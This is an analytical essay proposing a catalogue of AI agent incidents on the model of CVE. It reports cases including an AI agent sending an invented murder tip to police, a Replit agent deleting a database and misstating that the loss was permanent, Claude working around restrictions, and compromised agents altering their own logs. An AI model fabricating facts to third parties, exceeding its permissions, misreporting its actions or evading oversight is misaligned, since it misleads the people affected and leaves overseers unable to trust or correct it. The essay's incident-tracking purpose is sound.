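| Safeguards | Instructions: in force, with a gap. Approval before submission: not reported. Anthropic's monitoring: no discovery for 72 days. Police website: tip marked as spam, reason not reported. | B |
| Model and scaffold | Claude Haiku 4.5. Scaffold, tools and settings: not reported. | B |
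| Number of comparable runs | Not reported | None |
| Realised harm | A false entry in the police tip records, and the work of tracing it | B |
| Potential harm | A wasted investigation, suspicion of an innocent person, distress to the victim's family | Editor |
| Behaviour | 10581, version 1: gives invented information to a third party as fact | Editor |
| Suspected cause | The model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic's view, which may change. | B |
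| Missing control | A check before the agent submits a form to a real organisation | Editor |
| Other lists | CVE: none. CWE-1426: weak match. OWASP: tool misuse and exploitation. | Editor |
| Severity | Kept in a separate, dated list of assessments | – |

The table has 19 rows for eight fields, mostly because several fields need more than one answer. It would be longer for the espionage campaign and shorter for a user's one-line complaint.

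An editor shouldn't choose between the two dates for notifying the police without evidence, even though the discrepancy looks trivial. The police have publicly criticised the delay, so the editor would be taking sides. Both dates may be correct, as Anthropic may have made contact on the 7th and handed over its findings at a meeting the next day.

The suspected cause needs similar care. Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In the case of the false tip, nothing had blocked Haiku, and Anthropic offers a different explanation. Someone summarising the report in a hurry might still record persistence as the cause.

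A yes-or-no field for realised harm, like the one in the Agent Incident Registry, would also have been hard to fill in consistently. One editor could reasonably answer yes, because police had a fabricated tip in their records and had to look for it, and another no, because the tip went to spam. The specimen describes what happened instead. If the catalogue needs a yes or no for its statistics, the editors should write a rule for near misses and check that two coders apply it the same way.

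### Why severity needs its own field

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3. The MOVEit flaw, which attackers used against real organisations, scored 9.8. The scores are close because the basic CVSS score measures how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage that could do, not how many victims there were. CVSS has optional adjustments for known exploitation and for a customer's own set-up, but people usually quote the basic score.

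A table of the four cases sorted by CVSS score would therefore put EchoLeak first, although it had no known victims, and could not rank the other three, which affected real people or organisations.

The score also depends on judgements that people can dispute. Microsoft scored the leak 9.3, judging that it reaches beyond the vulnerable component and does serious damage to secrecy and slight damage to data integrity. If another scorer decided that the damage stays within Copilot and that the attacker can read data but not alter it, the same formula would give 7.5. The rating would drop from critical to high without any new information about the flaw.

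CVSS works even less well for the false tip. One scorer might reason that the model put false data into a police system over the internet, without an account or anyone's help, and call that slight damage to integrity, which gives a score of 5.3. Another might reply that the form accepts text from anybody and worked as intended, so there was no damage and the score is 0. Both have applied the formula correctly. Neither score would change with the seriousness of the alleged crime or the time detectives spent on the tip.

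OWASP is developing a scoring system for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by 2026. It starts from CVSS and accounts for features such as an agent's autonomy and tool use. This addresses a shortcoming of CVSS, since a flaw in an agent that can send payments is worse than the same flaw in one that can only draft them. But none of the four cases seems to have a published AIVSS score. Kumar and colleagues, who cite AIVSS, warn against treating their OWASP labels as severity scores and don't think their registry can support automated severity decisions.

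AIVSS would be hard to use in a catalogue of this kind because a case like the false tip has no sensible CVSS score to start from. Outsiders also usually can't find out how much autonomy an agent had or which tools it could reach, so the adjustment would be partly guesswork, even though the score is given to one decimal place. If editors do record such a score, they should also record the answers used to calculate it, so that someone can correct one and recalculate.

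Even a perfect severity formula would not give a permanent score, because the facts change. On the day the Replit agent deleted the database, its assurance suggested that the loss was permanent. Once Lemkin had restored the data, the deletion was much less serious. If the entry's definition or number had included the severity, the catalogue would have needed a new entry for the same event.

People who agree on the facts may also disagree about how much they matter. Anthropic judges that its October cases had "minimal real-world impact". In a statement quoted by ABC News, the police stress real victims and grieving families, and call the delay unacceptable. Anthropic was mostly assessing consequences, while the police were also assessing what it means for a machine to pose as a witness, so a catalogue shouldn't average their judgments.

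Severity should therefore be a list of dated assessments, each with the assessor's name, the method and its version, and the reason. New assessments go at the top, and old ones stay in the list. For the false tip, the list would begin with assessments from Anthropic, whose model sent the tip, and the police department, which received it, so readers could see each assessor's role in the incident.

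Behaviour entries shouldn't have a severity. The entry "Gives invented information to a third party as fact" covers an invented tip about a murder, a lie to a receptionist and a made-up reference number on a parcel form. A single severity score would be wrong for at least two of these.

### What outsiders could not fill in

Outsiders could never have opened a record for the false tip. Police had it on file for 81 days before Anthropic told them that a language model had written it. Anyone who found it among the spam would have taken it for the work of a crank.

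Even the developer has to search a large number of transcripts to find incidents. Anthropic first looked for security-test incidents in about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, it discovered a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or roughly 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe or worse.

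Anthropic published the result on 9 September and found the false tip 19 days later. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it much less severe than the four incidents. But a catalogue that recorded only "481 million transcripts searched, four incidents found" would make Claude's misbehaviour seem rarer than it is. A record of a search should include what the searchers were looking for and how serious a case had to be to count.

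When outsiders do hear of an event, they can usually fill in the action, part of the trigger and some of the harm. Authority, safeguards and the scaffold are much harder to fill in. Kumar and colleagues found that public sources were missing details on tools and safeguards, and had too little information to analyse the agent's authority, whether the damage could be undone, or the size of financial losses. The missing fields are largely the ones that would help another company prevent a repeat.

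I think a catalogue should accept a record with only an action, a date and a source, and make the other fields optional. If it made them compulsory, it would receive fewer reports and more guesses. The Replit case would have been worth publishing on the first day, even with half its fields blank.

The blanks need different labels, though. "Not reported" means nobody has told the editors. "Not known" means the developer has looked and can't tell. "Withheld" means somebody knows and has a reason not to say. Anthropic left names and some details out of its October report because the organisations asked it to and because the details could expose weaknesses in their systems. The second reason will no longer apply once the organisations repair those systems, so a "withheld" label should include a date for the editors to ask again.

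Some information should never appear in the public record. For example, Pustozerova and colleagues want investigators to have the tokens the agent used to log in to other services, but publishing those tokens while they still work would give others access to those services. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence an operator should keep from what a report should disclose, and the catalogue should do the same. The operator keeps the full logs, the editors see enough to check the eight fields, and the public sees the fields.

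The editors would then depend on the companies whose agents failed for most of the useful information about the failures. Logs only partly solve this, because a compromised agent may alter its own logs, and attackers who know what a report must contain can try to keep their actions out of it. In the specimen, most of the facts have grade B, and most of those come from Anthropic. The grade has its own column so that readers can see this without reading the footnotes.

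## Getting competing organisations to use it

An agent catalogue needs facts from competing companies that would rather not discuss their failures. CVE also needed rival companies, but the first ones it recruited had much less to lose because they sold programs that looked for flaws in other people's software.

### Vendors who planned to wait

When the CVE list launched in September 1999 with 321 entries, it already had a 19-member Editorial Board. The CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024) describes the early board as a mix of tool vendors, academics, other security companies and MITRE. MITRE sold no competing scanner, so vendors could print CVE numbers without advertising a rival's product.

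Some vendors were still lukewarm. On a mailing list that October, Marcus Ranum of NFR, which sold intrusion detection software, wrote that his team probably wouldn't rewrite its alerts to use CVE names unless there was "a huge demand for it". More than 500 of those alerts would first have needed CVE entries, more than the whole list contained. He suspected other vendors would also wait and see.

In *RE: The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, Ted Doty (1999) of Internet Security Systems (ISS) replied that CVE wouldn't replace his company's own database soon either. He explained that customers liked to sort a scanner's checks, for example to see only the high-risk ones that might affect a certain operating system. CVE had neither the information nor the structure for that.

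But Doty also called a common tag "a pretty decent win", and ISS was already adding a search by CVE name to its scanner because this was fairly easy. ISS could keep its own names, descriptions and categories, which customers paid for, and add the CVE number next to them. Both vendors complained that CVE was too basic, but that also made it easy to adopt. A fuller list would have competed with the databases the vendors were selling.

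### Labels, advisories and government buyers

MITRE also gave vendors something to advertise. A company could declare its product "CVE-compatible", which meant, roughly, that customers could search it by CVE number and see CVE numbers in its results. By December 2000, 29 organisations had declared 43 products compatible, according to the CVE Program.

Five years later the total was over 230 products and services from more than 140 organisations, according to an email to the CVE board quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Happy Birthday, CVE!* That total includes companies that had only declared an intention to be compatible. 53 products, fewer than one in four, had official compatible status.

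Makers of operating systems began to put CVE numbers in their security advisories. An administrator who read an advisory would want to look up its CVE number in a scanner, which gave the scanner's maker another reason to support CVE numbers.

The American government then began to recommend CVE and, in some cases, require it. NIST recommended in 2002 that federal agencies use CVE. In June 2004 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides computer systems to the military, issued an order for security applications that required products to use CVE identifiers. Federal rules for desktop computers later required agencies to check their machines with approved scanners, and CVE was one of the standards used to approve them. In 2011 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, adopted a recommendation based on MITRE's old compatibility requirements.

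Government buyers can't have started the spread of CVE, because 43 products were in the compatibility programme before NIST's 2002 recommendation. How much they contributed afterwards is harder to tell, because that recommendation and the 2004 order both fall between the two counts of products, and some of the later vendors would surely have joined anyway. But after June 2004, a company that wanted to sell scanners to the military had little choice but to support CVE.

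### Letting software makers number their own flaws

Until 2016 MITRE assigned nearly all CVE numbers itself, and it couldn't keep up. Lisa Olson of Microsoft, a member of the CVE board, recalls sending MITRE a spreadsheet of her company's latest flaws when she remembered to. Reserving a number used to take days or weeks and now takes seconds.

In October 2016 the CVE Program changed its rules so that CNAs had to publish their own records. This meant more work for a software maker, but it also gave the maker control over when and how a record about its product appeared. Staying out didn't keep a company's flaws off the list, because a "CNA of last resort", originally MITRE, assigns numbers to flaws that no other CNA covers. The CVE Program gives these figures:

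| Year | CNAs | Records published | Share from CNAs of last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 24 | 6,457 | 100% |
| 2017 | 78 | 14,644 | 50% |
| 2020 | 144 | 18,364 | 42% |
| 2023 | 354 | 28,961 | 21% |
| January to September 2024 | 408 | 28,392 | 16% |

The CNAs of last resort published about 6,100 records in 2023, slightly fewer than in 2016, so the other CNAs account for all of the growth between those years. The table's count of CNAs in 2016 is uncertain because the same report gives 45 elsewhere. By September 2025 there were more than 460 CNAs, according to CISA (2025).

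Four founding board members write in the anniversary report that some open-source developers still hold a grudge about the old backlogs, which caused years of delay. An agent catalogue that invites reports from everyone before it has the staff to process them could cause the same resentment in its first year.

### CWE's slower spread

Using CWE takes more effort than using CVE. A vendor can look up a CVE number, but to choose a CWE number someone has to understand the faulty code and find the right entry among more than 900. The benefit also comes later. A company that knows which mistakes its programmers keep making can prevent some of them, which leaves it with fewer vulnerabilities to manage, as Help Net Security's *Inside the 2024 CWE Top 25* points out. For years, a software maker could also leave the CWE field blank and let NVD fill it in.

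CWE began with companies that sell code-checking tools. According to MITRE, the groupings it had used for CVE were too rough to describe what those tools could find. In 2005, MITRE's PLOVER project therefore sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities into 290 types. With a common list of mistakes, a buyer could compare what two tools covered.

MITRE was slow to give CWE's users a formal say, though. A board for CWE and CAPEC first met in 2020, 14 years after the first version of CWE, according to MITRE's *CWE/CAPEC Board Meeting #1* (2020). Its members included several makers of code-checking tools. A year later, the first item on the board's agenda was what to do about negative feedback from the community, according to MITRE's *CWE/CAPEC Board Meeting #6* (2021). By then, MITRE had set up a group to make the lists easier to use.

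The annual Top 25 gives people who will never read 900 entries a reason to pay attention to CWE. At the first board meeting, members discussed how to get the next Top 25 into the press and how to explain its shortcomings to the public. The ranking depends on the weakness types in CVE records, so MITRE also has a reason to want better data from the CNAs.

In April 2024 the CVE Program asked CNAs to supply weakness types and severity scores themselves, and began publishing a list of those that did so regularly. Over the next six months the number of CNAs assigning CWE types rose from 202 to 236. But the total number of CNAs also grew, so the share rose only from 55% to 57%.

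By CISA's later count, 79.9% of the CNAs that had published anything in the previous six months included both kinds of data in August 2025. This percentage leaves out inactive CNAs, so part of the gap between 57% and 79.9% comes from a different way of counting. But CISA's own figure still rose substantially, by 9.4 percentage points in a year. MITRE evidently thinks there is more to do, since one aim of a group that CWE launched in September 2026 is "broader industry adoption".

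### Why CAPEC fell behind

CAPEC 3.9, released on 24 January 2023, added only four attack patterns. MITRE then surveyed its users, and the last item on CAPEC's news page, dated 13 March, thanks them for their answers. By July, the CAPEC home page directed people who wanted to join ongoing discussions to the CWE site.

MITRE had tried to revive interest the year before with CAPEC's first user summit, 15 years after the list began. MITRE's *CWE/CAPEC Board Meeting #8* (2022) includes among the summit's aims learning how people were using CAPEC or might use it. According to Summers in *CAPEC User Summit Transcript*, participants wanted a way for programs to query the list, more training material, and one interface for CAPEC, CWE and ATT&CK. These requests were reasonable, but MITRE was late in finding out what users needed, whereas CVE had scanner vendors on its board from the start.

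MITRE's *Organization Usage*, last updated in June 2022, describes 15 organisations and projects that used CAPEC. Many of them make tools for testing software or for working out how somebody might attack it. The security company Praetorian, for example, used CAPEC to choose which attacks to try on a client's product. IBM used it to group the attacks its researchers had seen in 2016. IBM's *CAPEC: Making heads or tails of attack patterns* explains that the methods behind CAPEC were similar to those of CVE, which security staff already knew.

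CNAs also used CAPEC, though not often. Jay Jacobs, who analyses CVE data, found CAPEC numbers in 14,806 CVE records, or roughly 5% of the list. These records came from 256 CNAs, so a good many companies had at least tried the field. But *Drop support for CAPEC ID* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that CAPEC came last when the CVE Program asked people in April 2025 which record fields they valued. A CVE working group then discussed removing the field. The record's design can't have helped, because it puts attack patterns under "impacts", which Jacobs finds strange.

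One common explanation for CAPEC's decline is competition from ATT&CK, MITRE's list of what intruders do inside networks. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls ATT&CK probably the most commonly used framework of its kind. It cites a 2022 survey in which 48% of organisations used ATT&CK extensively for security operations and 41% used it to a limited extent. ATT&CK also records which groups of attackers use which methods, so a bank can rehearse an attack by the group it fears most. An analyst with time to learn only one list would probably choose ATT&CK.

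But the two lists have different purposes. MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison* recommends CAPEC for designing and testing applications and ATT&CK for defending networks. Researchers have often combined them, according to *SoK: The MITRE ATT&CK Framework in Research and Practice* (2023), and at least two companies on MITRE's usage page, AttackForge and vFeed, used CAPEC partly as a link to ATT&CK. Competition may well have drawn attention away from CAPEC, but it doesn't explain why people who test applications didn't keep CAPEC going, since ATT&CK is no substitute for them.

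A better explanation is that hardly anybody needed a CAPEC number to get something done. An administrator needs the CVE number to match an advisory with a scanner's results, and a programmer can use a CWE number to see what kind of mistake to look for. The CAPEC number often adds little, because people can infer the general attack from the weakness type, as in the MOVEit case. This explains weak demand better than it explains why MITRE stopped releasing new versions in 2023, because outsiders can't tell whether MITRE was responding to weak demand or to limits on money or staff.

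### Causes and lucky circumstances

The evidence for some of the steps in CVE and CWE's spread is much better than for others:

| Step | Main effect on companies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short entries that vendors could add to their own | Lower cost | ISS was adding a CVE search to its scanner within weeks of the launch |
| A host with no competing product, and a board that included vendors | Less suspicion | Plausible, but there is no similar list with a commercial host to compare |
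| The compatibility label | A reason to join | 43 products before NIST's recommendation |
| The 2004 military order | Access to a large customer | Strong for military suppliers, unclear for others |
| Delegated numbering | Faster service, and control over publication | Other CNAs account for all the growth in records from 2016 to 2023 |
| Public recognition for CNAs that supply weakness types | A little good publicity | 34 more CNAs did so in six months, but the share hardly rose |

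CVE was also lucky in ways that a new catalogue can't copy. Many customers already owned several scanners and were annoyed that they couldn't compare the results. More importantly, listing a flaw in somebody else's operating system didn't hurt a scanner company's reputation, and it may even have helped sales. An AI developer, by contrast, risks its reputation when it reports its own agent's misbehaviour.

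The catalogue should probably start with firms that sell tools for testing or monitoring agents, rather than with the developers. These firms are the closest equivalent to the scanner vendors of 1999. If one advertises tests for 90 kinds of misbehaviour and another for 60, a buyer can't tell which tool covers more, and Christey had the same problem with scanners. Buyers could compare the tools if each test had a catalogue number beside it, and each firm could keep its own reports, scores and advice. Insurers and the organisations that run existing incident databases might also join early, since they have to compare cases from many developers.

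Large customers could then do what the American military did in 2004. For example, a hospital group that runs agents from three suppliers could require in each contract that failure reports use the catalogue's numbers. This is a modest demand, because suppliers would only have to put the information their contracts already require into a form that the hospital group can compare with other reports.

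CVE's last-resort rule might bring in the developers too. If the editors open a record whether or not the developer cooperates, the developer has a reason to take part: to correct mistakes and add what it knows about the model and the safeguards. The pressure would be weaker than it is for software, because a researcher can buy a copy of most programs and look for flaws in it. No outsider could have traced the false murder tip in Philadelphia to Claude.

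### The first steps for agents

In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that sets standards for cloud and AI security, announced that the CVE Program had authorised it as a CNA, an organisation that can assign CVE numbers. The announcement, *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), is mostly about AI agents and could easily give the mistaken impression that the Alliance now numbers their flaws.

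The scope the Alliance announced as a CNA covers only vulnerabilities in its own software tools, a limit that TechInformed, a technology news site, also noted. If somebody finds a flaw in another company's purchasing agent, the Alliance can't assign the CVE number under that scope. Its role may grow, because it is organising projects with other CNAs on how to coordinate agent vulnerabilities and fill gaps in CVE and NVD. Even then, little agent misbehaviour would meet CVE's definition of a vulnerability.

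*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, covers flaws in general-purpose AI systems, including flaws unrelated to security. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of conduct for the people who look for them; disclosure programmes at AI companies, with legal protection for researchers who follow the rules; and shared arrangements for passing a report to everyone it may affect.

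Longpre and colleagues point out that some flaws carry over from one company's system to another's. Wording that gets one model to ignore its rules may well work on four others. A researcher who finds such wording today would have to locate five reporting addresses, fill in five forms and perhaps accept five sets of terms. A coordinator could take one report, give it a number and send it to all five companies, and each could reply under that number.

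The proposal mainly helps outsiders who find flaws and want to report them. It helps less with failures that only the developer or its customer can see, such as the false tip. The catalogue has to rely on legal duties or promises for those.

### Duties and promises to share incidents

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical care, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

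These duties won't fill a public catalogue. The reports go to officials, who may have good reasons to keep them confidential. The duties also apply only to "serious" incidents, which means deaths, grave harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that splits a £900 order falls well below that threshold, and so, probably, does an invented murder tip that ended up among the spam. Many of the cases that could warn other operators in time are minor ones like these.

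Regulators could still help at almost no cost by adding an optional box for a catalogue number to the official form. Companies would then have a reason to look up the right entry, and authorities in different countries could tell whether they were dealing with the same behaviour. Authorities could also publish yearly totals for each entry without identifying any company, provided the numbers were large enough to hide individual cases.

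Promises cover more companies but are less binding. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, a November 2026 report by The Next Web, describes a commitment to share alerts about serious incidents but no deadlines, so a company could wait a year to send an alert and still say it had kept its word. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

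The signers will still need a way to tell whether two alerts describe the same problem. A catalogue could offer them its identifiers and record format now, before each company designs its own. A common format would be easy to adopt now because no signer would have to convert years of old alerts.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Legal risk deters both researchers and companies. A researcher who tests somebody else's agent may break the terms of service, and possibly a computer misuse law, and could lose their account or be sued. Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour, in which the company promises in advance not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. The promise covers only that company's own actions, so if a test makes an agent email a third party, the third party could still complain.

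A company's detailed report may become evidence in a customer's lawsuit or a regulator's investigation, and a catalogue can't offer immunity from either. A government could offer some protection, as the United States does in aviation. Pilots and others send safety reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it has learned. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach of the rules. The scheme works partly because NASA doesn't enforce those rules. An agent catalogue could find an equally neutral organisation to receive reports, but only a legislator or regulator could limit the penalties.

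A fair objection to going that far is that if a developer could escape all liability by filing a form, people harmed by its agents would lose their claims against it so that the catalogue could have good data. The aviation scheme avoids some of this problem by excluding crimes and accidents. A similar limit for agents might protect reports of near misses while leaving victims of real harm free to sue with evidence from other sources.

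Concerns about reputation can deter disclosure even where there is no legal obstacle. The founding members of CVE's board write that some organisations still delay disclosing vulnerabilities because they fear a backlash from customers. CISA likewise describes a conflict between informing users and avoiding economic or reputational harm. CISA is arguing that the government should lead CVE instead of private industry, so it has an interest in stressing this conflict, but the founders' account supports its point.

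Counting reports alone would make the conflict worse. If one developer checks a million agent sessions and reports eight false statements to third parties, while a competitor checks nothing and reports nothing, a newspaper that ranked them by number of incidents would put the careful developer last. If the catalogue showed what each developer checked next to its reports, readers could at least see that the first one had looked. The catalogue should also state who found each failure and how soon the affected people heard about it.

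CVE's recognition list suggests that public credit has a modest effect. Within six months the list included 221 CNAs, 54% of the total, but many of them had been supplying the data before the CVE Program asked. Recognition would probably have even less effect on whether companies report agent failures, since a company risks much more by admitting that its agent lied than by adding a weakness type to a record it already planned to publish.

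Confidentiality is perhaps the easiest of the three obstacles to deal with, because the editors don't have to publish everything they see. They can reserve a number for a confidential report, as CNAs do for unpublished flaws, and let the affected companies use that number among themselves. They can first publish the behaviour and the type of safeguard that was missing, then add the rest when it is safe.

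Details of a software vulnerability usually come out when the maker releases a fix. Agent misbehaviour may never have a complete fix, so a developer could keep a report secret for years by saying it was still working on one. When the editors reserve the number, they should instead agree with the developer on a publication date, say 90 days later, and postpone it only if the developer can explain what harm publication would do.

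## Running and paying for the catalogue

A catalogue needs funding every year for staff to reserve numbers, follow up on publication dates and check records. CVE came within a day of losing its funding in 2025, even though companies and governments around the world depended on it.

### One contract

On 15 April 2025, news broke that MITRE's federal contract to run CVE would lapse the next day. If it had lapsed, people could still have downloaded the existing records from GitHub, but no new ones would have appeared, according to CPO Magazine (2025). Within hours, CISA extended the contract for 11 months. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that a CISA official later blamed a "brief renewal delay" during a broad review of contracts and stressed that CVE had never stopped working.

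That is true, but the programme would have had very little to fall back on if the contract had lapsed. *CVE at a Crossroads*, a think-tank report by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek (2025), points out that CVE had one sponsor and no reserve fund. The public knew little about its annual budget, and even CVE board members complained that they couldn't get information about its funding. Lord and Zabierek used to work at CISA.

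The extension ran out in March 2026, and the programme carried on. In August MITRE was still operating CVE under a federal contract, and CISA was still the only federal sponsor. Tod Beardsley, a board member who once worked at CISA, writes for runZero (2026) that CISA pays for CVE year by year, so the same thing could happen again.

### Where else the list could live

Some board members were already worried before the scare, partly because the programme shared so little information. They formed the CVE Foundation in August 2024 and announced it after the scare. They wanted the foundation, an independent non-profit, to take over CVE. It hasn't so far, and CISA has argued against the idea. Andersen, writing as a CISA official in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, argued that private bodies have conflicts of interest and that a government agency should stay in charge.

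The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. A 2022 EU directive had already required the database, although the timing makes it look like a response to the scare. ENISA says the database doesn't compete with CVE and relies on its identifiers, so it would have been a poor substitute if CVE had stopped issuing them. In November 2025 ENISA took on more of the work inside CVE by becoming a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, and it now wants to become a top-level Root like CISA and MITRE.

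GCVE, which the Luxembourg incident response centre CIRCL launched in April 2025, gives each participating organisation its own number and lets it issue identifiers without asking a central office. An identifier has the form GCVE-1-2025-0001, where the first 1 stands for the issuing organisation. GCVE reserves 0 for existing CVE numbers, so the MOVEit flaw is GCVE-0-2023-34362.

Such a system can keep issuing numbers if any single contract lapses. But two organisations can unknowingly give the same flaw different numbers, which brings back the matching problem that CVE was meant to solve. GCVE avoids this for flaws that already have CVE numbers, but it depends on CVE to do so.

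As a compromise, Leiserson and colleagues propose a single global catalogue, paid for by governments, charities and industry, that would issue identifiers and keep the basic records. National or regional programmes would build other services on top, such as advice for hospitals or lists of flaws that attackers are using. An agent catalogue could copy this split from the start. Identifiers and short descriptions cost relatively little to produce, and everybody needs the same ones. Investigations and tailored advice cost much more, and a German regulator may want something different from an American insurer.

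### Writing the programme into law

Two members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed an amendment to the 2027 defence bill that would give CVE a legal basis within the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. Money Congress approved for the programme would stay available until CISA spent it, instead of expiring at the end of a financial year. The amendment would also let CISA accept voluntary contributions from abroad.

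The amendment would replace the current board of 21 full members and three liaisons with a board of 15. CISA, NIST and the top-level Roots would have permanent seats. CISA's director would appoint the other members, but could remove a member only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty.

Beardsley likes much of this, even though he might lose his seat. He wants a board that can order the operator to improve the website and the data and then "actually see it happen in my lifetime". He worries most that other countries may set up their own numbering systems if CVE explicitly becomes an arm of the American government.

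Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office at CISA helped oversee CVE, told a conference in August that a law recognising the programme would be very helpful, but that one which "overdefined" how to run it could do harm. She gave the example of the pilot in which selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws that their own models find. As a result, CVE may need AI specialists among its leaders, and a law that fixed who could sit on the board might prevent that. The objection is reasonable, though agencies usually prefer fewer limits on their own discretion.

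The amendment had not reached a vote by August. According to runZero, the House Rules Committee listed it for debate in June, but the House voted down the rule containing that list. Government Executive reports that the amendment got no vote in July because the committee did not select it. Both accounts can be right if the committee drew up a new list after the June defeat. The Senate's version of the bill didn't mention CVE, so the negotiators who merge the two versions would have to add the provision.

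DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Cerkovnik was due to leave for a new job in November. Programmes like this often depend on a few experienced people, and having a legal basis doesn't make up for losing them.

An agent catalogue may never need a statute, but it will have some kind of charter. The charter should settle who is responsible, how the catalogue is funded and how people can appeal. Definitions, record fields and the mix of experts on the board should be easier to change, because in three years agents may fail in ways nobody expects now.

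### One funder or several

If a new catalogue receives 5,000 reports a year and an editor spends two hours on each, handling them would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time editors. Building a website and testing definitions would take additional time.

A single public funder is the quickest way to pay for the catalogue. Only one contract has to be negotiated, and the editors don't have to raise money or depend on the companies whose failures they list. CVE lasted 25 years this way, longer than most consortia. But a delay in signing one contract could have stopped it. A government may also have reasons to influence the list, for example if its own departments use agents that fail.

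Shared funding reduces the first risk considerably. If four funders each pay a quarter of the costs and one leaves, a reserve equal to one year's costs would cover the gap for four years. If a sole funder left, the same reserve would last one year.

Some of the money would probably have to come from AI developers, and Andersen's point about conflicts of interest applies strongly to them. If a developer pays a quarter of the editors' salaries, the editors may hesitate to publish a record it might object to, even if it never asks them to drop one. Shared funding can also be slow because every funder wants a say.

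On balance, several funders seem safer than one, with a limit on what each may give and a rule that all developers together provide less than half. Funders should commit for several years at a time and have no vote on individual records. The catalogue should also publish its budget. *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a statement by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, calls for "stable, transparent funding", and outsiders can't judge whether funding is stable without knowing how much a programme costs.

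The editors should also plan for a loss of funding. If each organisation that assigns numbers held a six-month supply, it could keep assigning them while somebody found a new host for the catalogue.

### More records than anyone can complete

CNAs published more than 67,000 CVE records between 1 January and 18 September 2026, about 257 a day. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year, twice the 2025 total. AI tools that find flaws quickly are one reason for the increase.

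NIST (2026) reports that submissions to the NVD increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025. But the CVE list grew by 18,364 records in 2020 and 48,185 in 2025, so annual additions rose by only 162%. NIST may count submissions differently, or it may have given the 2025 figure as a percentage of the 2020 figure (about 262%) instead of the increase. News reports on CISA's plans have since repeated the 263%.

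NIST has fallen behind by either measure. A contract for staff who enriched records lapsed in early 2024, and NIST has never cleared the backlog that built up. In 2025 it enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, but about 6,000 fewer than the number of new records. At the same pace, it would cover fewer than half of the 96,000 forecast for 2026. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

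On 15 April 2026 NIST therefore stopped trying to enrich every record. According to IT Pro, it still gives priority to flaws that CISA knows attackers have exploited, and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or that an executive order defines as critical. It aims to handle the exploited flaws within one working day. NIST lists other flaws without adding details, unless someone asks by email and an analyst has time. It moved backlogged records from before March 2026, except those for exploited flaws, into a category called "Not Scheduled".

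A flaw like the one in MOVEit would still get full treatment, because attackers used it. A flaw in a booking program for dentists probably wouldn't, and a dentist's IT contractor would have to rely on whatever the CNA had filled in. Even so, it is better for NIST to announce a limit than to let a backlog build up without telling anyone. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck told The Hacker News (2026) that NIST was at least setting clear expectations in public.

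NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. This saves work, but customers lose a second opinion on the scores that makers give their own products. NIST is still looking for a longer-term answer, and in August it asked the public how to modernise the NVD, with comments due by 13 October (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*).

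The people running an agent catalogue should decide before it opens which reports its editors will complete. Reports of realised harm are obvious choices, as are reports of behaviours that may affect many operators. But if the editors complete only those, nobody will be able to tell what the other reports contain, and any statistics will make the typical failure look worse than it is. The editors should therefore also complete a small random sample. Out of 10,000 reports, a sample of 500 would be enough for rough totals. If 50 of the 500 involved invented information, the share among all the reports would probably be between 7% and 13%.

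### Measuring quality in public

In September 2026, CISA published a white paper on what it calls CVE's "Quality Era", following a strategy it had set out a year earlier. The paper divides quality into four areas: governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of the records. Its possible measures include how fast the programme makes decisions, how reliably its systems run and how often CNAs have to correct records after publication. CISA set no targets or deadlines for these measures.

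Specialists liked the aims more than the plan. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich objects that nothing in the paper will fix what he considers CVE's most important problem, the growing share of new records without a machine-readable product identifier. Without one, a program can't reliably tell whether a record concerns software a company owns. Alrich leads a group that develops such identifiers, so he has a stake in the issue, but the initial MOVEit record, which listed "n/a" for vendor and product, had this problem.

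Condon objects that CISA could calculate many of the proposed measures today but doesn't publish them. That leaves no public baseline, so nobody will be able to show in 2028 whether the "Quality Era" improved anything. She also asks why these are the right measures and not just the easiest ones.

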